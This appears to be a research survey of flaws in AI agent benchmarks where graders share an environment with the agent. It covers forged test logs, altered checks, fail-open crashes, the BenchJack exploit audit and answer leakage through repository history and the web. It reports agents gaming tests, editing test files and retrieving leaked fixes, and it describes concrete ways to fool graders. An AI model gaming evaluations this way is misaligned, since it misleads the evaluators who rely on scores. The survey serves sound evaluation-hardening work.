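# Evaluations and monitors that share an environment with the AI system they measure

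## How an agent evaluation works and what it can share with the agent

An agent evaluation tests an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools to act. The agent runs commands, edits files or browses the web, reads the output and decides what to do next. An evaluator gives it a task, lets it work, and then checks the result. Researchers use the scores to track progress, companies use them to choose models, and governments look to them for early warning of dangerous abilities.

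The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that should prevent its actions from affecting anything important outside. Very often the sandbox also contains the test's grading code, answers or logs, or clear signs that a test is under way. The agent may be able to read, change or react to whatever it can reach, so the score may reflect something other than the ability or behaviour the evaluator set out to measure.

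### One task from setup to reset

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) follows a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. The agent must extend the interpreter that runs code in ABS, a small scripting language, so that a user can take every second letter of a word. For example, the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should return "ace". The tests contain this expected value, and the agent should not see them.

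Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, divide a run into six stages, and the ABS task goes through all of them.

The harness is the software that prepares the task, connects the model to its tools and collects the result. It starts a container, which is a walled-off set of files and processes that shares the core of the host machine's operating system. It puts the interpreter's source code and whatever tools the job needs into the container. DeepSWE uses the task format of a framework called Harbor, whose *Overview* describes a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script.

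The model reads the instruction and issues commands, which the container executes. It can test the interpreter on its own expressions any number of times. Meanwhile, the harness records the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls from this run in a transcript. A monitor, which can be a program, another model or a person, may also look for problems, either live or afterwards from the transcript.

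**Handover.** The agent's work must then pass to the grading step. For ABS, this means the changed source files. For other tasks, it means an answer file or the whole container as the agent left it.

**Grading.** The grader, which may be code, a model or a person, decides whether the attempt passes. Here it builds the modified interpreter, runs it on a list of expressions and compares the output with the expected values. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

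**Score collection.** In Harbor the test script writes a number, usually 1 or 0, to a file inside the environment, and the harness reads that file. This is a separate stage because the score can be wrong even when the tests are sound, if something other than the test script wrote the number.

After an attempt, the logs and scores go to whoever needs them, and the next attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment. Anything left over gives the new attempt a head start. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the version history from earlier attempts.

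### The trust boundary

The trust boundary separates what the agent can influence from what the evaluator relies on. Houlamy and colleagues draw it strictly, treating the agent, its environment, any code it produces and any file it touches as untrusted.

The agent can still influence grading after its turn ends at the handover, because grading usually runs code that the agent wrote. The tests for the ABS task, for example, call an interpreter that the agent has just rebuilt. The agent's code runs even if the evaluator shuts the model off before grading. An evaluation can share four things with the agent.

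One thing an evaluation can share with the agent is the place where grading runs. By default, Harbor runs the verifier, its name for the grader, in the same container as the agent, alongside the tools the agent installed. The score can then be trusted only if nothing the agent left behind has altered the tests, the programs they call or the file that contains the score. DeepSWE uses a separate container, but it applies the agent's changes there before testing, so any file the agent added is present when the tests run. The weakness is widespread. Houlamy and colleagues cite BenchJack, an automated auditing tool that got close to full marks on nine out of ten well-known benchmarks without doing the tasks.

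Protected information includes expected answers, hidden tests, reference solutions and grading criteria. Leakage occurs when any of it comes within the agent's reach during a run. This can happen by oversight. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the solution to a cybersecurity challenge in a configuration file. Some benchmarks try to prevent leakage by withholding grading material until the agent's turn ends. These include *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) and *sudo L7* (2026), which copies its marking criteria into the container only then. A program the agent left running could still read the material, so *sudo L7* stops leftover processes before grading.

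The recording equipment can also sit inside the agent's environment. Harbor provides a log directory within the container and downloads it after the run. Often the agent's own software runs there as well. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, the evaluators had to install products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI inside every task container, whereas Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, runs as a separate process outside. A log that the agent can edit or switch off is weak evidence about the agent. An investigator wants an independent vantage point, a place to observe from that the observed system can neither alter nor disable. One possible vantage point is the connection to the model. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* can route the model's requests through a proxy that logs them. Zheng and colleagues point out that even an untouched transcript does not record how the harness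 assembled the input to grading, or where the reported score came from.

The last is a set of cues that distinguish a test from real use. A sandbox may have directory names that match a public benchmark format, a suspiciously tidy problem statement, or an instruction to find a secret string called a "flag". A model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used is called evaluation awareness. If a model can tell, its behaviour in the sandbox may not represent its behaviour outside it, even if nobody tampers with anything. Moving the grader to another machine doesn't help, because the sandbox looks just as artificial as before.

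### Ways a result can mislead

A false pass is a pass awarded to an attempt that did not do the intended task. It often comes from reward hacking, which means raising the measured score by means other than doing that task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's account of CAISI's review of its own logs, attributes the problem to a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built. NIST's *Background*, from the same review, argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. That seems right for scoring, but it would be a poor rule for judging a model's character.

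A false failure occurs when the grader rejects work that did the task. Anthropic describes benchmark tasks whose instructions set a threshold for agents to reach, while the grading code required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Crashes can cause either kind of error. A harness that treats a crash, a timeout or a missing result as a pass is called fail-open, and it can produce false passes. A harness that marks every crash as a failure will sometimes reject good work.

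An evaluation can also understate a capability even when the grader judges every attempt correctly. The agent may have had poor tools or failed to start. On some *TerminalWorld* images, the package installer failed, so the harness could not set up third-party agents, while Terminus-2, which needs no installation, was unaffected. A model that recognised the test might also hold back on purpose. These causes are hard to separate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark with strict numerical answers, and 95% after Anthropic fixed grading and task errors and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. The new score combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the corrections and how much from the set-up.

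Tests of conduct can be wrong in two corresponding ways. An agent that notices the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, making it look too safe. The test conditions may also bring out conduct that ordinary use would not. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with some safety filters disabled. An agent's conduct in those tests may well look worse than it would to a customer.

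### Why evaluators share environments

All this is a reason to keep the grader well away from the agent, which is easier for some tasks than for others. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to find the winning moves in a picture of a chessboard and write them to a file, so the grader only has to read that file. In the ABS task, however, an evaluator cannot reliably tell from the source code whether the interpreter returns "ace". The evaluator has to run the interpreter, and this is easiest where the agent built it, because everything it depends on is already installed there.

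Grading in a separate sandbox is also difficult because the agent's work has to be copied into it. Harbor (2026) introduced this kind of grading as an option on 15 May 2026, and its announcement acknowledges that the grader receives only the files that the task author lists, and no running processes. If the task was to set up a web server, the grader needs to check a live process, and a folder of files is a poor substitute.

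Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of two coding benchmarks to a design that separates the agent, the tests and the verdict. They converted 180, at a median cost of about $10 a task. Most of the other 22 needed something like a running service, or set a speed target. The result suggests that much of the sharing in use today comes from defaults and convenience rather than from the nature of the tasks, although two benchmarks are a small sample and both consist of technical work at a command line.

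Network access is harder to remove, because programmers look things up and install packages, and an agent without a connection is doing a different job. Harbor leaves the network open unless the task author restricts it. CAISI had left it open on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, so that agents could install what the tasks required. OpenAI's o3 also used it to download newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. AISI allows open internet access because it wants to know what models can do, including how they could be misused. During one such test in July 2026, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Restricting access more would have made the test safer but less informative about the agents' capabilities.

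### Exposure, use and effect

Claims about compromised evaluations often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a path to a wrong result exists (exposure), whether a particular run used it (use), and how much it changed the reported number (effect).

Exposure is a property of the task and its infrastructure, so an auditor can often establish it before any agent runs. Finding exposure does not show that an agent took advantage of it. Zheng and colleagues examined a task in which the agent had to group telecom records by customer and could access the correct groupings in a public repository. In one run, the agent built a proper solution from the supplied records. In another, it downloaded the groupings and converted them into the required format. Both runs received full marks, so judging either one required evidence of what the agent had done, not just its score.

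An agent can use what it shares with an evaluation without changing the result. CAISI found several models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits did not affect their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, five models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But AISI reports that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating. An agent can also take a forbidden shortcut and still do the job correctly, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) allows for by scoring correctness and exploitation separately.

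Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what the score would have been otherwise. Averaging across models can also hide it. Hamin and Edelman report that in 0.2% of CAISI's logs on SWE-bench Verified, a model passed by gaming the tests, and they call this figure a lower bound. All the cases came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, on five of 498 tasks. These cases could account for about one percentage point of that model's score, which is enough to matter in a close ranking.

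A more direct method is to block access to the answers and run the test again. NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, blocked the site that hosted many of those answers, and saw performance fall by about 15%. That drop may overstate the effect of looking up answers, since the site may also have offered legitimate help.

The same questions apply to cues and logs. A sandbox may contain signs of a test that a model never notices, or that it notices without changing its behavior. An agent may be able to edit its own log but not do so, or it may edit the log without changing what the investigators conclude.

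## Graders that run where the agent worked

A correct test can still give a false result. It depends on an interpreter, libraries, settings files, a test runner that starts each test and counts the passes, and a log or file that carries the outcome to the harness. An agent that can change any of these may be able to change its score without doing the task.

SWE-bench is a useful example because many people rely on it. The agent reads a real bug report from GitHub and submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's source code. According to SWE-bench's documentation, the harness then prepares a container, applies the patch, runs the project's tests, decides whether the patch resolved the issue and compiles the results.

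### Forged reports

The container is fresh, so nothing the agent installed or left running during its session can interfere with the tests. But as Houlamy and colleagues point out, the harness takes its verdict from the test log. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a patch can influence that log. Before testing, the harness restores the test files listed in the benchmark but leaves any other file the patch adds. A patch can therefore include a settings file that the test runner loads automatically, and this file can overwrite the outcome of every test. The log then shows passes even though the bug remains and the original tests are all present and unaltered.

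The harness relies on the log to record what the tests found, but the program that writes the log has already loaded a file from the agent, so the agent's code could affect what the log contains. The maintainers know about part of this problem. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the harness's code includes a note that a patch can print lines that look like passes. The harness catches these lines only when the test command also ends with an error.

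An agent may also be able to forge the score directly. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 difficult software tasks, the agent and the grader take turns in the same sandbox, and the harness reads the score from a file in a folder the agent can write to. The design assumes that only the grader will write there.

An agent can also pass a weak test without forging the report. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, a blog post about an earlier audit, describes a Terminal-Bench task that requires a fast calculation written in C. The tests check that a compiled C file exists but never call its functions, so an agent can leave them empty and do the calculation with a standard Python library. The report of a pass is then accurate, but the tests check too little. Faulty tasks are also common. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench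 Pro, a related benchmark, are broken. Moving the grader to another machine would not fix a weak test, and an agent could still forge a report if the tests were better.

### Altered checks

Sometimes the report accurately reflects the check that ran, but that check is not the one the author wrote. The author wrongly assumed that the tests, the scoring code and the tools they call would be unchanged when grading began.

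In the simplest case, the agent edits test files that the grader then uses. Houlamy and colleagues graded 1,374 attempts twice, once with each benchmark's own grader and once with a grader that always uses the authors' tests. The verdicts differed on 18 attempts. In 12 of these, the agent had edited the test files to fit its own code or had added tests that did not compile, and the benchmark's grader used those tests. Programmers often edit tests, so the agents may have been doing ordinary work rather than trying to cheat.

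An evaluator can restore the test files before grading, as SWE-bench does, but the tests also depend on many other parts of the environment. In one Terminal-Bench task, the grading script uses a download program to fetch the test runner. An agent that replaces this program can make the script install a modified runner that reports success, even though every test file is intact.

Comparing files may not reveal that a grader has been changed. In Frontier-CS, a benchmark of computer science problems, the grader loads the submitted code into its own process. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that a submission can replace the scoring function in memory without changing the copy on disk.

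The change can also come after grading has started. Another Terminal-Bench task asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the program as Python first, and Houlamy and colleagues found that this run can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. Inspecting the container at the handover would reveal nothing wrong, because the replacement would not have happened yet.

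### Crashes that count as passes

A grader that fails open relies on errors being unrelated to the agent. That assumption is weak when grading runs the agent's code or reads its files, because either can cause an error. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions, the scoring code catches any error and returns an empty score. Wang and colleagues found that later steps do not treat an empty score as a failure, so a submission that breaks the scoring formula avoids a failing mark.

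This can happen without an attack. In five of the 18 disagreements that Houlamy and colleagues examined, the tests had crashed and the benchmark's own grader counted them as passed. All five came from attempts at the same DeepSWE task, by agents that had only been asked to solve it.

Failing open also makes forgery easier. If FrontierSWE's test script stops before it writes a score, the harness collects any number the agent left in the score file.

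### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how many popular benchmarks have such weaknesses. They reviewed past incidents, sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw, and built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for these flaws.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, or even a process |
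| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as program code, which can happen even on a separate machine |
| Judge prompt injection | A language model does the grading and follows instructions hidden in the agent's answer |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts an answer that merely contains the expected words |
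| Evaluation logic gaps | Some path through the scoring code skips the real check or passes by default |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a log or score file that the agent could have influenced |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require, such as administrator rights |

BenchJack works in three stages. During reconnaissance, it reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks and maps every point where the grader handles something the agent produced. It then scans for the eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary code-checking tools, and notes how serious each flaw is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point with a standard agent set-up, using only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. It cannot modify the benchmark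 beforehand.

The audit covered ten benchmarks of software engineering, machine learning, web browsing, desktop use and other work. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines quite different kinds of task, its exploit scored below 90% but still passed every task in one database section.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage, because most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw matters more than dozens of single-task flaws. Isolation failures were less common than some other types of flaw, but they tended to expose every task. The main exploits on six of the ten benchmarks relied on isolation failure, trust in untrusted output, or both.

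These results show which exploits are possible, not how agents ordinarily behave. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code, was told to find an exploit, and could keep improving it. An agent in a normal evaluation has a task to do and may never see the grading code. CAISI found test gaming in only 0.2% of its logs on SWE-bench Verified, where BenchJack could pass almost every task. A near-perfect exploit shows that a score that looks honest could be worthless, but it isn't evidence that any particular published score is worthless.

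Houlamy and colleagues provide a second measure of exposure, using Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Their coding agents wrote 429 attacks tailored to individual tasks, and the benchmarks' own graders accepted 230 of them. This is a share of attacks rather than tasks, so it is not comparable with BenchJack's scores, but it also suggests that graders are exposed to attack.

### Why a shared environment resists patching

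Wang and colleagues tested how well patching protects benchmarks from exploits by giving BenchJack's findings to a second coding agent, which tried to repair each benchmark. After one round, almost all of the original exploits had stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

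The four that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Repeated patching and re-auditing brought all of them below 10% within three rounds, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. All four were selected because the first patch had worked well on them, so they are not representative of benchmarks in general. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger auditor, or BenchJack with more time, might find one.

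Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. Those that stayed secure tended to isolate the agent well, score predictably and read results in a strict format. Where the agent and grader shared an environment or process, the patches were easy to bypass.

A grader that shares the agent's environment relies on many parts of it, which makes the grader hard to secure with individual patches. A patch can block one settings file or restore one program, but the next exploit can use a different library, a leftover process or another file on the search path. The defender has to anticipate all of these, because the agent needs only one that was missed. A program that checks for tampering has the same weakness if it runs in the same container, because it depends on the same software. By contrast, when a scoring rule accepts too many answers, correcting that rule can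 be enough.

The audit also produced a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark authors. The first item is to run evaluation code outside the agent's container or virtual machine. Others concern how the grader reads the agent's output, what permissions the agent has, and whether crashed tasks are dropped from the total without notice. Another item, simple enough for any benchmark, is to run an agent that submits nothing and investigate every task on which it scores above zero. This would expose some fail-open graders, but it would not expose forgery because the test agent doesn't attempt any.

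### Where existing frameworks run their tests

Popular frameworks differ in how much of the grading they keep away from the agent. The table draws on the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues and on the projects' documentation. It includes the Task Standard, a task format from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs.

| Framework | Where the agent's work runs for grading | What separates it from the grader |
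|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox the agent worked in | The scoring code runs in the evaluator's own process |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the patch applied | The harness decides the result outside, from the test log |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Separate user accounts |
| SWE-Lancer | The machine the agent used | Little, since grading reuses that machine |
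| Harbor, default | The agent's container | Little, since the test script and score file are in that container |
| Harbor, separate verifier | A second container | Only listed files cross over, but the tests and the submitted work share the second container |

UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that in Inspect AI, AISI's evaluation framework, scoring code runs as part of the evaluation, and only the work it requests through a special interface runs inside the sandbox container. The agent therefore can't reach a scorer that compares its written answer with a stored one. A scorer that runs a test suite usually has to do so in the sandbox, among whatever the agent left there, so relying on its result requires much more trust in the state of the sandbox. A single label such as "isolated" can mislead because Inspect evaluations may use either kind of scorer.

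METR's design gives the agent its own user account. METR's *Implementation* states that the agent cannot access files or processes belonging to root, the account with full control of the machine. This protects hidden files as long as the agent remains an ordinary user. UK AISI warns Inspect users not to rely on such a restriction against an adversarial model, because a capable one may gain root access within its container. Even if the restriction holds, the grader still measures files and programs that the agent controls.

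Harbor has been moving towards more separation. Its optional second container closes many of the routes described above, though submitted code that runs there can still interfere with the tests beside it. The Rewardkit Worker, a tool proposed in October 2026, runs submitted code under a restricted account inside the second container. Houlamy and colleagues note that the expected answers remain in that container, protected by file permissions, and that each task author must opt in to using the tool. According to the tool's design document, a grader can still fail open if it relies on the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Houlamy and colleagues' alternative, SplitBench, keeps the expected answers and the verdict in a separate trusted program.

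### When sound work fails

Sharing an environment can also make a score too low. The agent's work, the tests and the tools all use the same memory, disk space, processor time and network connection, and a shortage can cause correct work to fail.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though people and AI tools had reviewed the benchmark extensively before its release. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. Problems with the environment, including its resource limits, affected 29%. A task could have more than one fault. Version 2.0 is much older than version 4.1.0, which Terminal-Bench's current instructions (*Run*) use.

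The people who wrote the tasks set the resource limits based on what they had needed themselves. Some limits were so low that the reference solution or the tests ran up against them on memory or disk, so an agent could have submitted the reference solution and failed. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, allows at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and tests use. The audit team chose a fixed rule because tuning each task separately would have required many more runs and more subjective decisions.

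They then ran 19 agents on both versions. Some scores rose by more than ten percentage points and some agents moved by up to three places, but the overall ranking changed little. The two weakest agents did slightly worse, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard and these agents could rarely solve them. These changes reflect all the repairs together. The largest gains came from tasks whose instructions had not matched their tests, so more generous resources were not the main cause.

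The effect of time limits is clearer because Buchanan and colleagues varied them separately. With the standard limit, GPT 5.4's score differed by 20 points depending on the harness, and GPT 5.4 mini's differed by 30. Extending the limit closed the first gap and reduced the second to 5 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. Whether it is an error to count these as failures depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer may care about speed, but someone checking for a dangerous capability probably shouldn't conclude that a slow agent lacks it.

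The same task can behave differently on another provider's machines because container services vary in how strictly they enforce memory limits and how they connect the agent and grader to a network. Buchanan and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study that found that infrastructure configuration alone can shift scores on coding evaluations.

Small shifts of this kind are hard to distinguish from chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. The variation was considerable even at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness in a model's output. An evaluator who moves to a new cloud provider and sees a three-point drop would need repeated runs on both providers before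 blaming the new one.

Faults in the connection to the model can cause similar confusion. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models placed orders for companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to another model, Luna. The environment treated each failed call as an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation. Luna's calls failed because the evaluators' account was limited to 20 requests a minute, so without a separate count of failed calls, they would have looked like misconduct by the model. Seven later DeepSeek failures are harder to classify, because the model used its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens (units of text) on hidden reasoning and never gave an answer.

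Better records can help separate these cases. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists likely infrastructure failures on their own line, along with failures that either the environment or the patch might have caused. Both kinds still count in the overall totals, so the headline figure does not show them. Inspect now lets a sandbox provider report whether a program exceeded its time limit or the sandbox failed to respond. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, scorers that treated a slow program as a wrong answer previously did the same for every timeout, including those caused by the sandbox.

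Separate grading can also reduce some of these faults. Harbor notes that a second container can have its own resource limits and the grader's software preinstalled, which avoids a last-minute package download that might fail.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a crash. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a study of coding agents that start from another agent's unfinished work, restarts any run interrupted by a network, model-service or container fault. If the grader fails for infrastructure reasons, the evaluators repeat the grading on the saved files where possible, and they never record a grader error as a failure by the agent. This rule is fair when the fault is accidental, but an agent whose code can crash the grader might benefit from it, because its bad work would never receive a failing mark.

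Houlamy and colleagues use a stricter rule: they count a crash or timeout inside the test environment as a failure, because the agent's code controls everything there, and void an attempt only when something outside the environment breaks. This is probably safer when the agent might cheat, but it makes generous resource limits more important, since a correct program that runs out of memory also counts as a failure.

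## Answers and leftovers that reach the agent

An agent that copies the right answer will pass even a well-protected grader, because the answer is correct. The evaluator assumed the agent would have to work it out, and the submitted work may show no sign that the agent copied it.

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task using information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the task imitates. For instance, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up a fix that someone else will write next month. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from training data contamination, which occurs when a developer trains a model on data that includes the benchmark.

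Testing a model on a benchmark published after its release rules out training on the benchmark, but the model may still find the answers online during a run. Cutting off network access prevents that, but the model can still use answers it remembers from training. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, with no search or browsing tools. A leak during the run cannot explain those answers. The model may have trained on the questions or may already know many of the facts, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

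In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) counts recall as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. That seems fair in a study of how agents behave. But if the goal is to learn how well a model handles new bugs, remembered fixes are as misleading as copied ones.

### How answers get into a run

The simplest leak is a solution file that someone forgot to remove, like the configuration file that CAISI's agents found. Sometimes the leftover is only a hint. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The container included a copy of jq from after the fix. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed, and inferred that someone had already fixed it, which pushed it towards searching for the existing fix instead of writing its own.

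**Repository history** is a less obvious source of answers. Git, the program most software projects use to track changes, stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. To turn an old bug into a task, a benchmark author usually copies the whole project and winds it back to the commit just before the fix. But as Gui explains, this does not delete the later commits, which stay in git's storage until a clean-up removes them. The fix is therefore still in the project folder, even though the author assumes the agent can see only the earlier code.

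This leak appeared first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the second benchmark. Exploiting it can take a single search. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages, with the project's full history left in place. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look for the original fix, searched the history by issue number, and found a commit containing the same change as the official fix. CAISI also saw Claude Opus 4 read later commits on SWE-bench Verified, but never found it viewing the fix for the bug it was working on.

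Evaluators disagree about how much of a project's history to remove. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark that goes beyond bug fixes in a single project, deletes everything after the task's starting point and keeps the earlier history, which a real developer could consult. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead bans the usual commands for viewing history. Where the evaluators cannot enforce the ban in an agent's settings, they mark a successful run as failed if its transcript contains one of those commands. This probably fails some legitimate runs, because programmers also read history for ordinary reasons.

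**Newer package versions** can contain the fix an agent is being tested on, because many benchmark bugs come from published software libraries. Agents can download the corrected code from the same services they use to install software, so an evaluator who allows network access for installation has to trust the agent to fetch only what the task needs. OpenAI's o3 downloaded newer versions to read the fix. It also tried to make the tests run against a newer version instead of the code it was supposed to repair, but CAISI found that this never worked.

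**Public web pages** may contain the original fix, a discussion of it, or the benchmark itself. CAISI found o3 and GPT-5 using online walkthroughs on Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions. But Hamin and Edelman report that successful cases made up only 0.3% of the logs. One agent in Jain's study found a copy of a SWE-bench page that exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

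These sources overlap, so blocking only one may achieve little. The same fix may be both on the web and in the project's history, so an agent that loses access to one can still find it in the other.

Agents may look for an answer even when none is available. Gui tested recent coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 20 tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Gui blocked the network, removed all later commits and let the agents read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The agents typically began with an honest attempt and turned to the project's history when they got stuck. If they found nothing there, they moved to git's internal storage and then to the rest of the file system, where they looked for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests.

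Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest ones, so the results do not show how often agents do it in general. Some behaviour in Gui's most serious category, such as listing installed packages, can also be normal programming work.

Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment examines only finished models, so it does not test that explanation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) offers some support. MiMo's developers found that the official SWE-bench images, the packaged environments in which the tasks run, still contained the commits with the fixes. They warn that a model trained in these images can earn rewards by looking at future commits, and they observed this tendency in an experiment with Qwen3-32B. They measured it by counting keywords such as history-viewing commands,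 which may also count innocent uses. If Gui is right, models will still tend to look for leaked answers in an evaluation that no longer contains any.

### Cursor's sealed benchmark

Jain measured how much these leaks affect scores on SWE-Bench Pro by running the benchmark in a standard harness and again in a sealed one. Before each run, the sealed harness deleted the project's history and replaced it with a single commit. It restored the original history only for scoring, so that the tests would run as usual. It also blocked network access except to a list of services that supply software packages.

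Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These drops understate how often leaks may have rescued a failing attempt, because a model that can already solve a task has nothing to gain from a leaked answer. Suppose that sealing removed only invalid passes. Opus 4.8 could then solve 73.0% of the tasks unaided and would fail the other 27.0%. In the standard harness it passed an extra 14.1% of tasks, so the share of otherwise failed tasks that it passed was:

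(87.1 − 73.0) / (100 − 73.0) = 14.1 / 27.0 ≈ 52%

For Composer 2.5, the same calculation gives 20.7 / 46.0, or 45%. Composer lost more points, but it also had more failures that a leak could turn into passes.

The table applies this calculation to both of the benchmarks Jain tested. SWE-bench Multilingual contains bugs from projects in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard score | Sealed score | Share of otherwise failed tasks passed |
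|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 52% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 45% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 51% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 27% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 1% |

The last column is an upper estimate, because sealing can also remove legitimate help. Cursor deleted the earlier history along with the later commits, and its agents could not read documentation online. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges that some bug reports contain links or images that an agent without web access cannot open. If 4 of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost on SWE-Bench Pro were sound solutions that depended on such help, its genuine pass rate would be 77.0%, and the estimate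 would fall to 10.1 / 23.0, or about 44%.

This reasoning assumes that the sealing closed every leak, but the package services stayed reachable and could have supplied newer versions of the code. Chance may also have affected the estimate. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores can vary by several points, enough to change the estimate noticeably.

The many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro make the results even harder to interpret. If a test requires a detail that the instructions never mention, a sound solution can fail while a copy of the original fix passes. Opus 4.8 may therefore have failed some tasks in the sealed harness that were within its ability.

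Jain also had an AI agent audit the transcripts of 731 Opus 4.8 runs. The auditor saw the problem statement and everything Opus did, but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence its judgement. It concluded that Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

If the auditor was right that 63% of the passes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55 of every 100 tasks (0.63 × 87.1), yet sealing lowered the score by only about 14 points. The model could therefore probably have passed about three-quarters of those 55 tasks anyway, by solving the bug or by remembering the fix from training. The copied passes are still false passes, even though most of them made no difference to the score.

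The effect on comparisons between models was larger. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. The gaps were generally smaller for OpenAI's GPT models, so newer models do not all rely on leaks to the same extent.

An evaluator who repeats the experiment may get different numbers, because Cursor's copies of the benchmark environments predated SWE-bench's own removal of future commits. Agents also tried to find the answer more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor has some interest in the conclusion, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from non-public code, as a better alternative. However, it also published an unflattering result for its own model, which had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

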